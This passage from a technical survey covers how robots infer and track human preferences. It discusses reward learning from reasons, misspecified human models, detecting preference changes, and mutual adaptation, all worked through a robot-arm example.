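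With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe still reached 78% accuracy. Training the network to learn the reasons as well did almost nothing on its own, so the benefit came from preventing anything other than the reason from explaining the preference. More varied data also helped the model trained without reasons. With four tasks, its accuracy rose to 71%, and ReCouPLe's lead shrank to about seven points. On one of the other tasks, ReCouPLe did slightly worse than training without reasons. A program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and its reasons were always true, whereas people sometimes give a reason that sounds good instead of their actual one.

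In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road robot and tag their choices with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the choices and the tags. The researchers also tried regularisation, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. They added each learned reward, at a weight of 0.2, to a hand-written one. Three people then judged the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

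| Reward training | Reached the goal | Judges' preference rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65% | 23% |
| With reasons | 68% | 67% |
| With regularisation | 82% | 82% |
| With both | 73% | 80% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped a lot, but adding regularisation helped more and required nothing extra from people. The combination kept the robot farthest from obstacles. At a weight of 0.1, it also had the highest success rate, 78% compared with 75% for regularisation alone. This study didn't test what happens when a misleading correlation stops holding, which is when reasons should matter most. For the arm, occasionally asking "why?" after a surprising answer seems worth the few seconds it takes, but asking for a reason after every answer probably isn't.

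### Is the person teaching or just doing the task?

Some people demonstrate a task by simply doing it well, which researchers call literal behaviour. Others choose actions that make their preferences clear, which is called pedagogic behaviour. A robot that assumes the wrong kind of behaviour will misread the person.

Suppose a worker who minds the arm crossing the laptop always guides it around, while one who doesn't mind guides it around half the time. The robot considers both equally likely, then sees one demonstration that goes around. If it reads the demonstration literally, it infers a probability of 0.67 that the worker minds. If it reads the demonstration pedagogically, it becomes certain, because a teacher who didn't mind would have crossed the laptop to make that clear. That certainty is unjustified if the worker was just doing the task. The opposite error, reading a teacher literally,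 only leaves the robot less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and robot share the same payoff. A literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof compares both pairs with one in which the person and robot are both literal. If the person in that pair switches to teaching, the result cannot get worse, assuming they teach competently. If the robot switches to a pedagogic reading instead, the result cannot improve, because the literal reading was already the best response to a literal person.

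They then used demonstrations from 60 people in a grid world, some of whom knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot inferred rewards more accurately from both groups, although its advantage with the people trying to teach was not statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The literal model described 30% of the people trying to teach better than the pedagogic model did. In simulation, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, but that drop was too small to explain why it did worse than the literal robot.

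Cooperative IRL treats the person's actions as teaching, so it carries a risk that its simulations don't show. When a worker has a job to finish, it is safer to assume by default that their actions are meant to get the job done, not to teach the robot.

### The wrong rationality coefficient

If the robot uses only one kind of feedback and can fit weights of any size, a wrong β mostly rescales the reward. If it uses several kinds, a wrong β also changes how much each kind counts. Suppose a worker's comparisons have a β of 2, but their demonstrations are clumsy and have a β of 0.5. If they demonstrate route A, the probability of "careful" should fall from 0.5 to 0.43. A robot that uses β = 2 for both would lower it to 0.23, and the worker would have to choose B in more than one comparison for it to recover.

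*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that estimating β for each kind of feedback still helps when people's mistakes are systematic, even though no value of β describes such mistakes correctly.

Modeling a person's mistakes more accurately can help more. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared a robot that knew the bias with one that always assumed the usual formula with β = 10. The wrong assumption hurt learning far more than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot using the usual formula would infer that they consider the small reward almost as good as the large one.

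### How much a small error can matter

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and an encouraging one. It measures the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts the person's behaviour exactly and grows as its predictions get worse.

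In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, Hong and colleagues construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects, yet the squared error in the inferred weights is more than half the largest possible. This person has an extra preference for precisely the actions in the data, such as pushing the arm with a force of 3.217 newtons but not 3.218. Real people are unlikely to have such preferences.

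The encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

This requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the weights, both for the real person and in the robot's model. The number c measures how strongly the function curves. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a weight increases, it can't become more likely again at higher values. Many common biases satisfy this condition, but sensible behavior can violate it. In a small grid world from Hong and colleagues, moving up is the best choice when a reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

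The limit applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error in the weights requires a model with a quarter of the divergence. The limit also assumes that the data could identify the true weights if the model were right. If the arm asks only about A and B, the data can't do this, because many pairs of weights predict the same answers.

In simulations with short-sighted, overconfident and inexperienced people, the reward error shrank as the model of the person improved. The same happened with data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity. But in the game, the program had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and the "person" was a network trained to imitate all 10 players.

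A better model of the person does not always improve the learned reward. Hong and colleagues conclude that it steadily will, but their proof shows only that a better model lowers the upper limit on the reward's error, and the error itself may not fall every time. Milli and Dragan give a counterexample in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, but is worse at inferring the reward behind it. An engineer should therefore check a new model of the worker by the rewards it recovers as well as by how well it predicts answers. The laptop case is a different problem because the model there is badly wrong, predicting "B" 31% of the time for someone who says it 90% of the time.

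### Telling misspecification from random noise

The laptop's owner would answer questions about the three routes as follows, compared with the robot's predictions for each kind of worker:

| Question | Owner picks the first | Predicted if careful | Predicted if hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| M or A | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B or M | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a person who answers consistently but not as it predicts. Random flips pull every probability towards one half, so they can't turn 0.60 into 0.91. A higher β could, but it would also make a careful worker pick B over M more often, whereas the owner picks B less often. If M wins 18 of 20 comparisons with A, the engineer can be fairly confident that something is wrong, because a careful worker would produce a result that lopsided less than 0.5% of the time.

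Implausible weights are another sign that the model of the person is wrong. The only weights on time and clearance that reproduce all three of the owner's probabilities are about −7.5 and −4.5, which would mean the worker dislikes both saving time and having space. An engineer who forces the weights to be positive won't see this, so fitting them once without that restriction is worthwhile.

Engineers should also look at when the surprising answers occur. Random mistakes occur in all situations, or mostly when the options are nearly equal, but the owner's surprising answers appear only when an open laptop is under one of the routes. Fitting the reward separately to different layouts, or to demonstrations and comparisons, can expose a misspecified model, which often gives each group different weights. If the surprising answers begin on a particular day and continue in every layout, the worker's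 preference may have changed.

High accuracy on held-out answers doesn't show that the model is right, as the feeding robot example illustrates. A better test is to let the robot maximise its learned reward in simulation, then ask the worker to compare the resulting movement with an ordinary one they already like. If the worker keeps preferring the ordinary movement, more answers to the old questions won't fix the model. The engineer should ask the worker what is wrong with the robot's movement and check whether the robot measures it.

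## Detecting and following a change in preferences

A worker who used to answer "B" and now often answers "A" may be under a new deadline, have grown used to the arm, or have been careless on a few mornings. The methods described so far assume that the weights never change, so they treat a real change as noise and average it away. A robot that follows changes has to discount old answers, and the faster it discounts them, the more easily a few mistakes will mislead it.

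### A test for change

If a worker compares A and B 20 times and picks A six times, the totals could come from someone with a steady 30% chance of picking A or from someone who preferred B at first and later switched to A. Only the order of the answers can distinguish these two cases.

An engineer can score each explanation by its log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed answers. Scores closer to zero are better. A model with a steady rate scores 14 × ln 0.7 + 6 × ln 0.3 = −12.2, regardless of the order of the answers. If all six As came last, a model with one switch after the fourteenth answer and a 5% chance of a mistake on each answer scores 20 × ln 0.95 = −1.0.

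This comparison favors the switch model too much, because the engineer picked the switch date after seeing the answers. The switch could have come in any of the 19 gaps between answers, so a fair comparison subtracts ln 19, or about 2.9, from the model's score. The score is then −4.0, and the switch model still makes the answers about 3,800 times as probable as a steady rate does.

If the As were instead the 3rd, 7th, 10th, 13th, 17th and 20th answers, the switch model would make at least five mistakes wherever the switch was placed. Its best score after the same subtraction would be −18.7, so the steady rate, still at −12.2, would be the better explanation. A quick check needs no model. If the order of the answers were random, the chance of all six As coming last would be only 1 in 38,760.

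A 5% error rate fits someone with a strong preference. The careful and hurried workers in the running example make more mistakes, and with their answer probabilities the factor favouring the switch model falls to about 50. An engineer who expects a change in only one of every 20 runs of 20 answers would then have odds of about three to one in favour of a switch, which justifies asking another question but not much more.

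The engineer should run this test on the raw answers, because a noise filter such as RIME can discard the first signs of a change. A positive result doesn't show what changed. The worker's answers may differ because someone moved a laptop that day, even though the worker's weights are the same.

### How much people change

The guide-robot study by Hata and colleagues recorded how often each participant let the robot ask people to move or help, instead of speaking up themselves. Three of the six delegated at least 83% of the time in every week. The other three changed:

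| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

P5's preference seems to have switched abruptly. The percentages and the number of times participants acted imply that he spoke for himself on four of five occasions in the first week and on none of the next 14. If those four had fallen at random among the 19 occasions, the chance of all four being in the first week would have been about 1 in 775. He said that he had grown used to the robot and trusted it more. P6's figures look more like gradual drift.

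P1 is the difficult case. He delegated on about four of seven occasions in the second week and one of eight in the third, a fall so large that chance alone would produce it about one time in ten. A robot that concluded after two weeks that he had come to prefer delegating would have been wrong by the third. He explained that the museum was noisy in the second week and people often couldn't hear him. Crowding also varied from week to week for everyone, and the second week's routes were on a different floor, so some of the apparent changes may be steady preferences that depend on the situation.

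### Forgetting old answers

The simplest way to follow a change is a sliding window, in which the robot fits its reward only to the most recent answers. After ten Bs, an arm that uses its last ten answers needs five As before it rates "hurried" as more likely than "careful", while one that uses its last five needs three. However, the shorter window is wrong more often. If a careful worker never changes, mistakes alone will make the arm favour "hurried" about 6% of the time with five answers and 3% with ten.

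A window gives an answer full weight until the moment it drops out. Exponential down-weighting instead reduces each answer's influence gradually. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this into the loss used for training:

loss = sum over all answers of γ^age × −ln P(the answer the person gave)

An answer's age is the number of time steps between it and the newest answers, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With one answer per step and γ = 0.9, an answer loses half its weight in about seven steps, and all past answers together never count for more than ten new ones. In the arm example, four As would then outweigh ten Bs.

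The paper's method, NS-DPO, applies this loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In a small synthetic test, the true preference changed gradually over the middle third of 100 time steps. NS-DPO and a sliding window reached about the same final accuracy, much higher than that of plain DPO. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps than the sliding window, probably because it still learned from the older answers. Its final accuracy hardly varied for γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

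Son and colleagues then trained the language model Llama-2-7b on data whose labels changed partway through. In one dataset, one reward model labeled the early comparisons and another labeled the later ones. NS-DPO beat the methods that ignored time by up to 20 percentage points when most labels changed and the change came late. In another dataset, the labels shifted gradually from survey answers typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, versus about 55% for the ordinary methods. Writing the time step into the prompt made no meaningful difference. When preferences stayed the same, NS-DPO matched DPO.

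These are encouraging results for such a small change to the loss, but the researchers constructed every change themselves, and for one dataset they set γ using the known date of the change. An engineer at a workbench won't have that date. The paper's theory gives a rule for choosing γ:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

Here B is a limit on the total drift in the model's parameters, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. If the drift is four times as large, the memory should be half as long. The rule is hard to use directly because the engineer has to know B. Under standard guarantees for fixed preferences, halving the error takes four times as many answers. Under the NS-DPO guarantee, which allows for drift, it takes 16 times as many.

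### A Kalman filter for the weights

Besides its running estimate of the weights, a Kalman filter keeps a measure of its own uncertainty, which determines how far each new observation moves the estimate. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, apply one to corrections:

new weights = old weights + K × (features of the corrected trajectory − features of the robot's trajectory)

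Earlier methods used a learning rate that the engineer chose. The filter instead calculates the gain, K, from its current uncertainty about the weights (P), the noise in people's corrections (N), and the process noise (M), which represents how much the weights may have moved since the last correction.

The role of M is easiest to see with a single weight, treating each correction as a direct but noisy reading of it. Then

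K = (P + M) / (P + M + N)

and after each correction the uncertainty becomes (1 − K) × (P + M). With M = 0 and both P and N starting at 1, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/22 for the twenty-first. The filter is then averaging all the corrections equally, so it becomes less and less responsive. With M = 0.1, uncertainty comes back between corrections and the gain settles at 0.27.

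If a worker's weight on clearance drops from 2 to 1 after 20 corrections, five more corrections bring the estimate down to only 1.81 for the filter without process noise, but to 1.21 for the filter with it. When the weight doesn't change, however, process noise makes the estimate less precise. It varies around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.4, roughly twice that of the filter without process noise. Once its gain is constant, the filter with process noise is also a form of exponential forgetting, and a gain of 0.27 is equivalent to γ = 0.73.

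Process noise can differ between weights. A deadline may change how a worker trades clearance against time without changing where they want the part, so an engineer could give the weight on hand-over position almost no process noise. The robot would then discount old feedback only for the preferences that are likely to have changed.

Losey and O'Malley included M because people may not know exactly what they want, and they describe preferences as "noisily constant". They tested the filter on a simulated arm carrying coffee near a laptop and a table. The simulated person moved only one point of the trajectory at each correction, which violated the filter's assumptions about noise, but the filter still learned faster than the earlier method. The simulated person's preferences never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the filter can track drift.

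The robot can also use the uncertainty after a suspected change. Losey and O'Malley let the robot plan for the worst of several plausible sets of weights. In the arm example, route B's lowest reward across the two kinds of worker is 1.6, compared with 1.5 for M and 1.3 for A, so an arm planning this way would take route B until it was clearer which kind of worker it was working with.

### Allowing for a sudden switch

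A Kalman filter models changes in preference as many small movements, so when a person switches abruptly from "careful" to "hurried", its estimate shifts gradually over several answers. If the robot has a short list of possible preferences, it can model jumps directly. Before each answer from the person, it moves a small share of each preference's probability to the others, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule once the answer arrives.

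If the person's preference has a 5% chance of switching per answer, ten B answers in a row raise the robot's probability that the person prefers "careful" to 0.97, where it levels off. One A answer then lowers it to 0.77, and a second lowers it to 0.45. A robot that assumes fixed preferences would reach 0.9999 after the same ten B answers and would need eight A answers to reverse its belief.

| How the arm treats old answers | As needed to reverse its belief after ten Bs |
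|---|---|
| Preferences never change | 8 |
| Window of ten answers | 5 |
| Exponential forgetting, γ = 0.9 | 4 |
| 1% chance of a switch per answer | 4 |
| Window of five answers | 3 |
| 5% chance of a switch per answer | 2 |

Route A has the higher average reward only when the probability of "careful" is below 0.36, not just below 0.5, because taking A past a careful worker loses more reward than taking B past a hurried one. The arm with a 5% switching chance would therefore change routes after three As, and the one that assumes fixed preferences would change after nine.

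### Delay and false alarms

A careful worker gives two As in a row by mistake about 4% of the time, so an arm that reacts to two As will sometimes react when the worker's preferences haven't changed. The table shows the results of a simple rule that declares a change after a certain number of As in a row. The middle column gives the average number of answers before a worker who is still careful triggers the rule, and the last column gives the same average for a worker who has become hurried.

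| As in a row | Answers before a false alarm | Answers to detect a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 31 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 160 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 813 | 11.0 |

Each extra A cuts false alarms by a factor of about five or more and less than triples the delay, so waiting for the third A is usually worthwhile. The right number of A's depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the arm wrongly classifies a careful worker as hurried, it passes close to someone who minds. If it is slow to detect that a careful worker has become hurried, parts arrive a little late. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence before moving closer to a person than before moving away.

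The arm can also shorten the delay by asking the worker. After the second A lowers the probability of "careful" to 0.45, the answer to one more question about A and B would either lower it to 0.20 or raise it back to 0.69. Answering takes the worker a few seconds, and the arm can stay on route B in the meantime.

A robot that allows for changing preferences also can't permanently stop asking questions. If an arm is 99% sure the worker is careful, asking the worker to compare A and B would provide too little information to justify a penalty of 0.05 bits. But with a 1% chance of a switch at each delivery, the arm's confidence falls to 93% after seven deliveries without feedback, and the question becomes worth asking again.

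### Temporary deviations

Sometimes a worker really does want route A, but only for an afternoon. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, tested how well a smart-home assistant distinguishes such temporary deviations from lasting shifts. When someone makes a vague request such as "movie night", the assistant looks up similar past requests and what the person accepted or corrected. It gives each one a weight:

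weight = similarity³ × exp(−0.1 × age in days)

The assistant's probability for switching on a device is the weighted share of requests that ended with the device on. An interaction loses half its weight in about a week.

Lim and colleagues wrote 30 sequences of eight requests in which the preference stayed the same, changed briefly and then reverted, or changed permanently. They compared AdaHome with an assistant that retrieved stored preferences, added them to its prompt and updated the store whenever the preference changed.

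| Measure | AdaHome | Retrieval into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a steady preference | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returned to the old preference after a deviation | 80% | 10% |
| Adopted a lasting change | 100% | 30% |
| Average requests needed to adapt | 2.6 | 2.0 |

AdaHome took a little longer to adapt but was far more reliable. Part of the improvement came from reducing each request to a short phrase before searching for similar ones. Without this step, AdaHome recovered from deviations slightly more often (90%) but adopted only 70% of the lasting changes, and took 3.1 requests to do so. Different wordings of the same request made the evidence for a change harder to combine.

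The researchers constructed the sequences, so the results don't show how often real people deviate or for how long. AdaHome also learns only whether a device should be on or off. Its weighting is worth copying at a workbench because it discounts answers by their age in days, not by how many answers came after them. If a worker chose B ten times last Monday, five As this Monday would just outweigh them. If all the answers came on the same day, it would take 11 As. Discounting by the number of later answers would treat these cases the same, even though a worker has much more opportunity to change over a week than over ten minutes.

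### What theory guarantees

Researchers have modelled changing preferences as a dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one is preferred. The learner's regret is how much worse its picks were than the favourite at that time, added up over all rounds.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm that keeps a little weight on every option, however often it has lost, much as the switching filter never rules out "hurried". If preferences are constant for S stretches of time, with K options and T rounds, its regret grows roughly as

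√(S × K × T)

For gradual drift with total variation V, regret grows roughly as V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. The paper proves that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

Quadrupling the number of stretches doubles the total regret. If the number of stretches stays the same, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round. Drift is harder to follow, since halving the average takes eight times as many rounds even if the total drift stays the same. When workers keep changing at a steady rate, the number of stretches S grows along with the number of rounds T, and the guaranteed average regret never falls to zero, however long the robot works.

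The square-root guarantee also requires giving the algorithm S in advance. Otherwise, the guarantee grows in proportion to S, so for four stretches it is twice as large. An engineer rarely knows how often a worker's preferences will change, so a rough estimate from earlier workers could help.

These algorithms adapt passively, by letting new answers replace old ones. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, also study active methods, which look for a change and start learning again when they find one. One of their tests keeps the last w answers about each pair of options and counts the wins in the older and newer halves. If the two counts differ by more than a threshold b, it declares a change. The chance of a false alarm over T rounds is at most

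2T × exp(−2b² / w)

so a higher threshold quickly makes false alarms rare, but the test then needs a larger change or a longer window.

The guarantee requires too many answers to be practical at a workbench. The change from a careful to a hurried worker lowers the probability of choosing B over A from 0.80 to 0.31. Detecting even this large a change would take a window of about 206 answers to that one question, if the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 rounds and the chance of a late detection are each kept below 5%. A change half as large would take about four times as many. These are worst-case limits, and the simple rule of three As in a row does reasonably well with far fewer answers. The paper's simulations ran for up to a million rounds.

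Beat the Winner Reset, another algorithm in the same paper, is closer to something a robot could use. It keeps a current favourite and compares it with one challenger at a time until either has won a set number of comparisons. Each time the favourite wins a contest, the next one is longer. If it loses, the challenger becomes the favourite and the contests become short again. The algorithm doesn't need the number of preference changes in advance. Its regret guarantee counts only the better of the two options in each round, so testing a challenger adds no regret while the favourite is still the best option. This fits reasonably well with an arm that shows two routes on a screen and then takes the one the worker picks.

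Dueling-bandit algorithms learn about each option separately. A robot that learns weights can do better, because it also learns something about M from an answer about A and B.

### Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward moves

A robot can detect a change from a worker's behaviour without asking questions. Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, apply IRL to short windows of a person's recent actions and use each window's reward estimate to update a running belief. Gradual drift shifts this belief slightly with each update. If a single update shifts it sharply, the robot flags a change of intent. In simulation, the method tracked changing rewards and identified changes of intent, and a robot teammate that used it improved the team's performance.

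Short windows work best when each action is informative. In the arm example, three demonstrations of B raise the probability of "careful" from 0.5 to 0.95. If the worker spends most of the window on actions that a careful and a hurried person would do the same way, the estimate will be poor, and its random jumps may look like changes of intent.

If the reward may change at every step, some sequence of rewards can explain any complete recording of behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending a stretch for as long as one fixed reward can explain everything in it, then marks a switch and begins a new stretch. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches and that the computing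 time stays manageable as the problem grows.

Earlier methods had to assume a particular pattern of drift or be given the number of different rewards in advance. This algorithm avoids both, which is an advantage, but it needs the probability of every action at every step, or a good estimate of it. Shehab and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds. At a workbench, estimating those probabilities would take many recordings in which the worker's preferences change at the same point in the task, so the method seems better suited to analysing a repeated routine than to detecting a change caused by a new deadline.

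Other work tracks a changing reward as the data arrive. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a way to do this for sensing systems such as radar. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy together with a belief about which objectives currently matter. In simulated queues, mazes and control tasks, its system performed better than fixed-weight systems after the objectives changed.

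### When the goal changes halfway through

A worker may also change what they are making. The arm then has to bring different parts, even if the worker's preferences about speed and clearance haven't changed. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes. The person may switch recipes partway through without announcing it.

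Recipes share many steps, so some, but not all, of a person's past actions can still be relevant after they change their goal. For example, berries fetched for a smoothie can be used in a parfait. The robot therefore keeps several candidate action sequences, each a subset of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe, and adds every new action to each sequence. It assumes that the goal is the same as long as at least one sequence still fits a known way of making some recipe, and infers a switch when none does.

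The robot then works out which earlier actions still matter. It discards the actions used in the fewest recipes first, until the remaining ones and the latest action all fit a single recipe. In the smoothie example, it would discard the blender step before the berry step. It keeps up to three such sequences, because several recipes may still be possible.

The robot also chooses its own actions so that the person's next step will help reveal which recipe they are making. It scores each action by the number of still-plausible recipes the action would help, and looks three steps ahead for a sequence in which its own actions score highly. The high-scoring actions are steps that nearly every plausible recipe needs, so they are likely to be useful whichever recipe it is. Since nobody can repeat a step in this kitchen, the person is left with the more specialised steps, which narrow down the recipe.

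Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ordered pairs of a first and a second recipe, three times each. One simulated person never switched, another switched once and made no mistakes, and the third switched once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. The main baseline, Recursive Bayesian, allows for changes of goal in much the same way as the arm's switching filter, but it uses only a short history and waits for actions that reveal the goal to occur on their own. Two other baselines, Critical Decision Points and Information Gain Maximization, choose actions to reveal the person's goal but assume it is fixed.

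When the person switched, the new method found the correct recipe sooner than any baseline, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and guessed correctly more often. It also added few extra steps to a task that took 28.7 steps on average without mistakes. When the person never switched, the new method and Recursive Bayesian settled on the right recipe at about the same point, roughly halfway through, so the ability to detect a switch seems to have done little harm.

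The new method differs from Recursive Bayesian in both its longer memory and its choice of revealing actions, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. Revealing actions don't seem to be enough by themselves, because the fixed-goal baselines also chose them and still did badly after a switch.

In a much smaller physical test, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie with a real robot, then switched to a fruit parfait. The researcher used the same initial actions and the same action to reveal the change with each of two methods. The new method detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. Recursive Bayesian had trouble updating its guess until the final step. A guess counted as correct if the right recipe was among the top three. The researcher said each action aloud for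 the robot, knew how the system worked and made no mistakes, so the test shows that the method can run on a real robot but provides little evidence of how well it would work with ordinary users.

Several of the method's assumptions would not hold at a workbench. The robot needs a complete list of possible goals, so it can't recognise a product that nobody has entered. The method doesn't allow either partner to wait or repeat a step, but real workers often do both. The robot also took two to five seconds to choose each action, even with a fast graphics processor.

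The arm would still benefit from the method's mix of remembering and forgetting. If the worker switches to a different product, the arm should keep what it has learned about clearance and leave on the bench any parts the new product needs. It can then fetch the tools that every remaining product requires and watch which part the worker reaches for.

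## Deciding which changes the robot should follow

Suppose a worker who chose route B for a month now keeps choosing A, and a test for change confirms that this is more than a few slips. The test doesn't show whether the arm should go along with it. Four different histories could have produced the same answers:

| What happened | What changed | What the arm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The worker learned the task | Their skill, or their grasp of what the arm was asking | Trust the later feedback more than the early feedback |
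| The worker adapted to the arm | How they move around it, for example by leaning back as it passes | Measure clearance again and leave the weights alone |
| The worker reconsidered | Their weights | Follow the change |
| The arm pushed the worker into it | Their weights, because of how the arm behaved | Stop pushing, then ask again |

Confusing these can be dangerous. Suppose leaning back raises the clearance of route A from 0.2 to 0.6. A careful worker then gets 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.1 from A and still 2.0 from B, so they slightly prefer A even though their weights haven't changed. If the arm infers that they no longer care about clearance, it will also pass close when they are bent over the bench and can't lean back.

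### People who are still learning

People improve quickly when they start working with a robot. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people used a robotic hand that shared control with them, and their average completion time fell from 306 seconds on the first trial to 251 on the second and 235 on the third. Standard IRL would treat all three trials as equally good evidence of what they wanted.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) models the person as a learner. The robot keeps one simulated learner for each reward the person might have. After every demonstration, it updates each simulated learner with what just happened, then checks how well each one predicts the person's next demonstration. This lets the robot use changes in the person's behaviour as evidence about their reward.

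This can make a beginner more informative than an expert. In Giles and Chan's example, one action usually produces an apple and the other usually produces a banana. Suppose each action produces the wrong fruit 40% of the time, a liked fruit is worth 1 and a disliked one −1, and β is 2. An expert picks the better action for their favourite fruit only 69% of the time, because the two actions have similar expected values, so two choices give the robot 0.20 bits about which fruit they like. A beginner's first choice is random and carries no information about their preference. But a beginner who gets an apple and repeats the same action likes apples with probability 0.88, so the two choices give 0.47 bits.

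The beginner gives 0.47 bits no matter how often the wrong fruit comes out, because the robot sees which fruit they were reacting to. If the wrong fruit comes out half the time, the expert's choices give the robot no information, but if it comes out 10% of the time, they give 0.91 bits and the expert is the better teacher.

Giles and Chan found the same pattern in a slippery 5 × 5 grid world with 25 possible rewards. Learners were more informative than experts when both chose noisily (β = 2), and less informative when both were reliable (β = 10). After 181 demonstrations, a robot that modeled a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, assigned the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%.

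The robot doesn't need to know exactly how the person learns. When Giles and Chan gave it the wrong value for one setting of the learning rule, it still did far better in most cases than a robot that assumed the demonstrator wasn't learning. But all their demonstrators were programs that followed simple learning rules, and a worker may learn suddenly or pick up a trick from a colleague.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen et al., 2024) presents a method that infers the reward from how the learner's policy changes over time. Each demonstration contains too little data to reveal a policy, so the method groups neighbouring demonstrations into bundles. Larger bundles provide more data but mix older behaviour with newer, much as a sliding window does. The method worked on simple simulated motion-planning tasks, but it requires the learner's update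 rule and learning rate, which nobody can supply for a person.

For the arm, giving workers a few practice rounds before recording is simpler than modeling how they learn. The mistakes in Giles and Chan's mismatched models were worst in the earliest demonstrations, which supports this approach. Comparisons also help identify learning. If a worker's demonstrations move from M to B over a week, but they preferred B in the on-screen comparisons all along, the change is in their skill rather than their weights.

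### People and robots that adapt to each other

Some changes in people's feedback are responses to the robot's behavior. In the guide-robot study by Hata and colleagues, some of the blind participants learned to wait until the robot seemed unable to make progress before intervening. Treating their waiting as approval of the robot's route would have been a mistake.

*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) studies a person and a robot carrying an object together through gaps between obstacles. The robot scores each path by its length and collision risk. People perceive both differently, so the robot considers a range of possible perceptions. It estimates the probability that the person wants a given path as the share of those perceptions under which that path looks best.

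The robot leads at first and tracks how stubborn the person is becoming:

stubbornness = starting stubbornness × exp(accumulated discomfort / η)

At each step, the person's discomfort grows by the probability that they wanted to go another way. Their stubbornness rises with discomfort, but more slowly if they are more tolerant, which is represented by a higher η (eta). While stubbornness is at most 1, the robot chooses the path, giving more weight to its estimate of the person's view as stubbornness rises. Once stubbornness exceeds 1, the robot follows the person for the rest of the task. For example, if stubbornness starts at 0.5 and there is a 60% chance at every step that the person disagrees with the robot's path, they take over after 6 steps if η is 5 and after 18 if η is 15.

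Mahmud and colleagues first asked twenty people how likely they were to take each path in pictures of four layouts. They fitted the weight on risk to three layouts and tested it on the fourth. The model predicted 4%, 18%, 46% and 32% for the paths in that layout, and people's average answers were 8%, 15%, 41% and 36%. The participants then watched videos of a robot leading and said when they would stop following it, which gave a value of η for each person.

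In simulation with a tolerant partner (η = 15), the team's cost was 6% to 23% lower than when the robot always followed the person. With a sensitive partner (η = 5), it was less than 4% lower. In one layout, the person initially preferred a different path from the robot's. By the time a tolerant person took over, the team had gone so far that the robot's path had become the better one for them too.

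That person's weights never changed, only their position, so the robot should not conclude that they now agreed with it. The cost in this comparison was also the robot's measure of distance and risk. A robot that never gave way would probably do best by that measure, so the result doesn't show that people were better off. Nobody in this study carried anything with a real robot, and waiting for someone to lose patience is easier to accept in a video than while holding a heavy object.

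In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey present RILI, a method that lets a robot estimate a person's current strategy and the rule they use to choose the next one. One worker might copy the robot's last choice, another might avoid it, and a third might ignore the robot. An earlier method, LILI, assumes that everyone changes strategy by the same rule.

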